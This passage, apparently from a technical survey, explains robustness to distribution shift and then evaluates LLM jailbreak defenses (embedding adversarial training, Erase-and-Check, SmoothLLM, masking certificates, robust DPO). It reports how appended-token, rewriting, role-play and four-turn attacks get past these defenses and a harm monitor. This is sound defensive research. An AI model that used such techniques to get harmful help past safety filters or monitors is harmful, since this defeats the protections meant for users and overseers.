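Aspirin now affects the prediction only through its effect on pain. Suppose 10% of patients have cancer. Without aspirin, 80% of those with cancer and 20% of the others report pain, and aspirin halves both figures. If a patient reports no pain, the probability of cancer falls to 2.7% without aspirin but only to 6.9% with it, since the aspirin may have relieved the pain. These probabilities stay the same under any prescribing policy.

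For this protection, the designer needs a correct diagram of causes and effects, with every unstable mechanism marked. If the effect of aspirin on pain also differs between hospitals and the diagram omits this, the protection no longer holds. The designer must also be able to do the calculation from the recorded data, but hidden variables can make this impossible.

In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) object that protection against unlimited changes can be too cautious. A doctor's decision to order a test suggests that the patient may be ill. In the worst imaginable shift, doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. A model that ignores tests would be unaffected by this shift, but it would lose useful information to guard against something no hospital will do.

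One approach limits how far the log-odds of ordering a test may change. An increase of 1 raises a testing rate of 50% to 73%. The approach then uses an approximation to find the most harmful change within the limit and estimate the loss it would cause. In an image classification task, this approximation found more harmful shifts than a reweighting method and estimated accuracy more reliably. It is designed for small changes, so it can't replace a guarantee against large ones.

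Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, test a finished model in a related way. The user chooses which variables may change and which must keep their distribution, and the method finds the part of the data, say 60%, on which the model does worst. In a medical example, they varied how doctors order tests while keeping the patients' ages the same. But the method can only change how often recorded situations occur. They note that data from an emergency department can't show how a model would perform in intensive care, where some events are missing from that data.

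### Watching for the moment the ball fails

A designer can also compare deployment data with the training data and respond when the estimated distance exceeds $r$. But the estimate includes sampling error from both data sets.

Ignoring constants, reducing one of these errors to 0.05 takes about $20^m$ examples for inputs with $m$ numbers. That is 8,000 examples when $m = 3$ and about ten trillion when $m = 10$. Images contain far more numbers than this, so checking the radius directly is infeasible for them.

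It is much easier to monitor a single number between 0 and 1, such as the model's confidence in its answer. About 1,060 deployment inputs are enough to estimate its distribution to within a Wasserstein distance of 0.05 with 99% probability. This follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error of an estimated distribution function. A busy website collects that many inputs in minutes, but a clinic with 20 patients a day needs 53 days.

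Such a check can prove that the shift has exceeded the radius, but not that it hasn't. Suppose the radius is 0.1 and the confidence changes by at most 2 per unit of movement in the input. A shift within the radius can then move the distribution of confidences by at most 0.2, so a measured change of 0.3, accurate to within 0.05, proves that the shift is larger than 0.1. A small change doesn't prove that the shift is within the radius, because inputs can move a long way without affecting the model's confidence. If the confidence can change by more than 10 per unit, the threshold exceeds 1, the largest change possible, and the check can never detect a shift.

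A simpler check tests whether new inputs differ from held-out training inputs by more than chance would explain. It doesn't compare the size of the change with the radius, so it can flag harmless changes. Even when nothing has changed, a daily test with a 1% false alarm rate goes off three or four times a year.

Detecting a change in the rule when the inputs stay the same requires labels, so none of these checks can do it. With about 1,060 labeled deployment examples, a designer can estimate the error rate to within five percentage points with 99% confidence, whatever the size or kind of shift. But labels often arrive late, as when a bank learns whether a borrower will repay only after making the loan.

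After an alarm, the system can abstain and pass cases to a person. This assumes someone is available and does better than the model on the new data. If the system abstains only on unusual inputs, it will still answer inputs that look familiar but no longer follow the old rule.

Retraining can correct for a changed rule, but it needs labeled data from the new environment. The census experiments suggest that even a few dozen examples can help. The retrained model will be suitable only while the environment stays roughly as it was when those examples were collected.

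The designer can also enlarge the ball, as Guo did after failures in the simulation with an abrupt change. This helps only if the chosen distance can represent the shift, and the larger ball may lower the model's accuracy.

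## What can a bounded radius mean for language models?

A language model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A pixel value can rise by 1/255, but there is no intermediate value between the words "safe" and "unsafe". A distance between texts therefore has to count changes or compare the texts after turning them into numbers, and neither method follows meaning closely.

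Suppose someone asks, "Is it safe to take these pills together?" A ball with a radius of one word around this question includes the version that replaces "safe" with "unsafe", which reverses the right answer. It excludes "My doctor prescribed both of these, so can I have them at the same time?", which changes nearly every word but hardly affects the answer.

One-hot encoding gives each token in the vocabulary its own coordinate, which is 1 for that token and 0 for all others. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that replacing one token with another then moves the input a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt2$. The distance is the same for every pair of tokens, so a token's synonym is as far from it as its antonym.

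Changes in a model's output don't track changes in meaning either. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, note that swapping in synonyms can cause wrong predictions, and Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, try to make models less sensitive to harmless rewording. According to *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025), some parts of a prompt are more vulnerable than others, so the number of edits is a poor guide to their effect.

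### Moving the numbers instead of the words

The first layer of a language model replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers. These numbers can change by small amounts, so the gradient methods used for images also work on them. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, use these methods to defend against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model give harmful help that it would normally refuse.

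Each safety example consists of a harmful request, a harmful reply and a safe reply. A projected gradient search shifts the embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_n$ of the request to make the harmful reply as likely as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta_1\|\le\varepsilon,\,\dots,\,\|\delta_n\|\le\varepsilon}\ \log p_\theta(\text{harmful reply}\mid e_1+\delta_1,\dots,e_n+\delta_n).$$

Training then makes the safe reply more likely relative to the harmful one on the shifted embeddings. The training also includes ordinary questions and answers to keep the model useful.

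The radius $\varepsilon$ was 0.05 for each token. The shifted embeddings usually match no real word, and the number of embeddings stays fixed, so the ball excludes any request with a token added. Fu and Wang nevertheless tested the models with real text. Four of their six attacks append tokens to the request, and two rewrite it. The table shows one attack of each kind, before and after training. The win rate is the length-adjusted share of comparisons in which a judge model picks the tested model's answer over an older reference model's.

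| Model | Success of appended text | Success of rewriting | Win rate on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
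| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

Training on tiny shifts inside the ball thus gave considerable protection against changes outside it, but it also made the models much less capable, especially Mistral. A model that answers everything badly also gives less help with harmful requests, so some of the protection may come from this loss of ability. A variant that evens out the singular values of the embedding matrix (the factors by which the matrix stretches different directions) raised Vicuna's win rate to 65.1% but lowered Llama-3.1's to 29.7%.

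To explain the protection, Fu and Wang analyze a linear model with a single attention layer and prove an upper bound on its error under attacks on the input. The embedding radius $\varepsilon$ appears in the bound only in a denominator of the form $\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the trained embedding matrix. For a given matrix, a larger radius therefore lowers the bound. But if $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1, a radius of 0.05 increases the denominator by less than a thousandth of a percent, so the theory can't account for effects as large as those in the table.

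Latent adversarial training applies the shift deeper in the network, to the activations that one layer passes to the next. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) describes a version that otherwise works like the embedding method, using a shift of limited size to make an undesired reply more likely. If the designer can't specify the undesired reply in advance, the shift instead pushes the model away from the desired one. Activations differ in scale between layers, so a radius of 1 can be large in one layer and small in another.

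*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that this kind of training needs more than 150,000 examples and can make the model much less useful. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation needed by training only a small part of the model, but tests the method only on classifiers. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) combines shifted embeddings with a divergence ball around the training set, which gives more weight to the requests hardest to defend.

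### Counting tokens

Certified defenses for text usually limit the number of tokens an attacker may add or change. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) examines several, including Erase-and-Check, which assumes that the attacker has appended at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request. It deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to $d$, runs a safety filter on each result, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. One version is the original request, so the defense detects attacks at least as often as the filter detects harmful requests with nothing appended. That rate was 92% for one filter and 99% for another.

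The guarantee requires up to $d+1$ filter runs per prompt, each of which can raise a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, allowing for $d = 20$ added tokens blocks 19% of harmless prompts. Real errors on overlapping texts are correlated, so the actual figure should be lower.

SmoothLLM, a defense related to randomized smoothing, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the replies. Its guarantee assumes that changing $k$ characters of the attacker's text makes the attack fail. If each of ten copies has an 80% chance of escaping the attack, the vote succeeds 99.4% of the time, but if the chance is 30%, it succeeds only 15% of the time. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) allows for a small probability that the altered attack still works. In both guarantees, the radius describes how fragile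 the attack is, which the designer can't know beforehand.

Another approach hides most of the tokens at random and takes a vote over many such samples. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, always keep the system's own instructions visible and sample only from the user's text. Suppose that text has $n$ tokens, each sample shows $k$ of them, and an attacker replaces $r$. The probability that a sample shows none of the replaced tokens is

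$$\rho=\binom{n-r}{k}\Big/\binom nk.$$

Those samples are the same with or without the attack, so the correct answer can lose at most a fraction $1-\rho$ of the votes. If the vote was unanimous and there are two possible answers, the correct one keeps its majority when $\rho$ is above 50%. With 10 of 100 tokens visible, $\rho$ is 52% for six replaced tokens and 47% for seven, so the certificate covers at most six. With 70 visible, $\rho$ is 30% for a single replacement, so this argument certifies nothing. Cheng and colleagues state a weaker condition than their proof establishes, so the much larger radii they report are not certified.

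Hiding more tokens improves the certificate but leaves the model less text to use. *AdaptDel* (2025) adjusts the share of deleted tokens to the length of the text, which improves certified accuracy, especially on long texts. Even with these methods, a certificate that covers six replaced words also covers the swap from "safe" to "unsafe" in the pills example, where keeping the same answer would be a mistake.

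### A ball around preference data

Developers often train language models on comparisons that record which of two replies was judged better. These judgments may not match those of later users. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train on such comparisons. For each one, it computes a margin $m$, which measures how much more the model being trained favors the preferred reply over the rejected one than a reference model does. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, so training pushes the margin up.

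Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, put a Wasserstein ball around the whole set of prompts, replies and judgments. They can't search this ball directly, so they approximate the worst-case loss by

$$\frac1n\sum_i\ell(z_i)+r\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_z\ell(z_i)\|^2}.$$

The second term penalizes a loss that is steep at the training examples. The theorem behind the approximation applies to order-2 balls whose radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. A shrinking radius suits sampling error but not a lasting disagreement between two groups of users. The method is therefore a heuristic for shifts of fixed size and provides no certificate of robustness to them.

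Robustness within a bounded radius can still help language models. In one experiment, a reward model scored replies by the emotions they expressed. The training preferences favored fear, and the test preferences moved gradually toward anger. Ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) got much worse as the preferences shifted, while the robust version remained stable.

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) uses separate radii for three kinds of shift: in the mix of groups in the data, in the prompts, and in the judgments. The radius for judgments is the fraction $\rho$ of labels that may flip. Allowing for these flips adds $\rho m$ to the loss when the margin $m$ is positive, so the best margin is $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ instead of infinity. With $\rho=0.05$, the best margin is 2.9, or 95% confidence in the preferred reply. As in the earlier example with flipped labels, this lowers confidence even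 in judgments that all users agree on.

They also compared DPO with the Wasserstein version by Xu and colleagues. For the shifted test, they changed the group mix, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and altered the rule that generated the preferences.

| Base model and test | DPO | Wasserstein DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, no shift, average accuracy | 86.9% | 84.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, shift, average accuracy | 82.6% | 84.2% |
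| Qwen2.5-0.5B, shift, worst group | 76.4% | 78.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, no shift, average accuracy | 88.8% | 87.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, shift, average accuracy | 87.4% | 86.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, shift, worst group | 82.6% | 81.2% |

The single ball helped one model under shift and hurt the other. Jian and Yang's method had the highest average accuracy in every test on both models, which supports matching the radii to the kinds of shift. But they built the shifts themselves, using the same three categories as their method, and they used reward functions in place of people.

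### Does a larger model tolerate a larger shift?

Language models can pick up a task from a few solved examples in the prompt (in-context learning). Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, ask how well this works when the tasks shift. In their theory, a task is a list of $d$ regression weights, and the examples are inputs with noisy outputs computed from those weights. The weights follow a normal distribution, and an adversary can choose any task distribution within an order-2 Wasserstein distance $r$ of this one.

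The model has one layer of linear attention. With $N$ examples in the prompt and an attention width of $m$ (the number of dimensions in each attention head), the worst-case loss is at most

$$R_0+C\,r\sqrt{\frac dm}+\frac{r^2}{2\sqrt N}+O\Big(\frac1N\Big),$$

where $R_0$ is the loss without a shift. When the second term dominates the added loss, a model with four times the width tolerates twice the shift. This is the result behind the title: the tolerated radius grows like $\sqrt m$. The third term doesn't depend on the width, however. With 16 examples and a permitted increase of 0.5, it limits the guaranteed radius to 2, however large the model.

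The role of width is also more an assumption than a finding. Zhang, Zhang and Liu checked key derivations by computer, but they assume the scaling factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ in their proof, and the lemma they cite for it does not contain the width $m$. Another lemma shows that the best model performs ridge regression, a standard method whose predictions don't depend on $m$. Two optimal models of different widths would therefore make the same predictions and be equally robust.

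In simulations with widths $m$ from 4 to 1,024, the tolerated radius grew roughly like $m^{0.45}$, close to the predicted square root. The researchers then flipped some of the labels in the prompt's examples for 21 real models with up to 7 billion parameters, and recorded the largest flipped fraction at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples, this fraction was 0.44, 0.51 and 0.59 for Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. With four examples, though, the 3-billion model slightly outperformed the 7-billion one.

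The researchers acknowledge that flipping labels does not correspond to a Wasserstein ball. The measure is also odd near its upper end, because a model that still answers correctly when most of the examples have the wrong label must be relying on what it already knew, not learning from the prompt. Models that did badly on unaltered examples tolerated almost no flipping, whatever their size.

Deployed systems are far from the setting this theory assumes. They have many nonlinear layers, and the shifts they face are changes in users' topics, wording and goals rather than in the coefficients of a regression.

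### Longer additions and other kinds of attack

Some experiments do go past the training bound in a controlled way. Fu and colleagues trained five models on harmful requests with 5 to 50 appended tokens and attacked them with up to 120. Their theory, again for one layer of linear attention, gives an error bound that depends on

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}},$$

where the two lengths are the numbers of tokens added in the attack and in training. If the attack becomes four times as long, doubling the training length keeps the ratio the same.

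When the attack used the same search method as training, the correlation between its success rate and this ratio was above 0.7 in all five models. Training with 20 added tokens reduced the success of attacks at every tested length by at least 30%. For two other methods of finding the added tokens, the correlation was significant in only some of the models. Training took 18 to 20 hours per model with 50 tokens, compared with 12 to 14 hours with 20.

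Training with 20 added tokens helped against two other kinds of attack, but raising the bound to 50 tokens brought no further benefit. The first attack rewrites the request. Its success rate against Vicuna fell from 84% to 42% after training with 20 tokens, but was 55% after training with 50, an increase that may be due to chance with 100 test requests. For Qwen2.5, the rates were 71% without this training, 25% with 20 tokens and 26% with 50. The second attack hides the request inside a fictional scene, and its success rate against Vicuna fell from 76% to zero after training with 20 tokens.

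Pratap and colleagues tested the certified defenses on fluent requests that use role-play, hypothetical situations or misleading framing. Such a request contains no separate block of text to delete, and changing a few characters leaves its meaning intact. They sent 100 of these prompts to six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. An average of 13.3% succeeded without any defense. The average was 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.2% with Erase-and-Check, whether Erase-and-Check could erase 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

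The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Without a defense, four of the six refused every prompt, even though no certificate covered these attacks, while Granite 4.1 complied with 56 of the 100. Some smaller changes are hard to interpret. For example, DeepSeek's compliance rate rose from 0% to 11% under Erase-and-Check, but a filter that only blocks prompts can't make a model more compliant, so the runs probably differed in some other way.

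Attacks on all six models succeeded more often, or for the first time, when the attacker spread a goal over four turns of conversation, each of which could look harmless. On average, the attacks succeeded in 42.1% of these conversations, with a range of 5% to 76%. A monitor added up the evidence of harm after each turn but caught only 12% of the successful attacks. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that this evidence tends to rise once an attack begins. The test didn't include a comparison without the monitor, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the longer format.

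Four turns is still short compared with the work of an agent that runs for hours. The agent reads files, web pages and the results of its own actions, and each adds text that the designer never saw. Even if each step independently had a 99% chance of going well, all 100 steps of a task would go well only 37% of the time. A change of language is also a problem for token bounds, because a faithful translation replaces nearly every token.

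### Better odds or a limit on harm

Bounded training is useful because it can help against attacks it doesn't cover. Nobody can train a model on every way to phrase a request, but finding small shifts of embeddings takes little compute. Fu and Wang's training runs took between 6 and 17 minutes and greatly reduced the success of most attacks they tried. This benefits a developer who wants fewer harmful replies across many users, if the model stays useful enough.

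Critics reply that users and attackers need not stay within any radius. Pratap and colleagues emphasize that when an attack breaks a certificate's assumption, the defense provides only the safety the underlying model already has. They used publicly available prompts not tailored to the defenses, so a determined attacker could do better.

A lower average success rate is also weak protection against an attacker who can keep trying. After Fu and Wang's training, appended text still succeeded against Vicuna 12.6% of the time. Ten independent attempts would have a 74% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts at the same request are probably correlated, which lowers this figure, but an attacker can switch to a different kind of attack after each failure.
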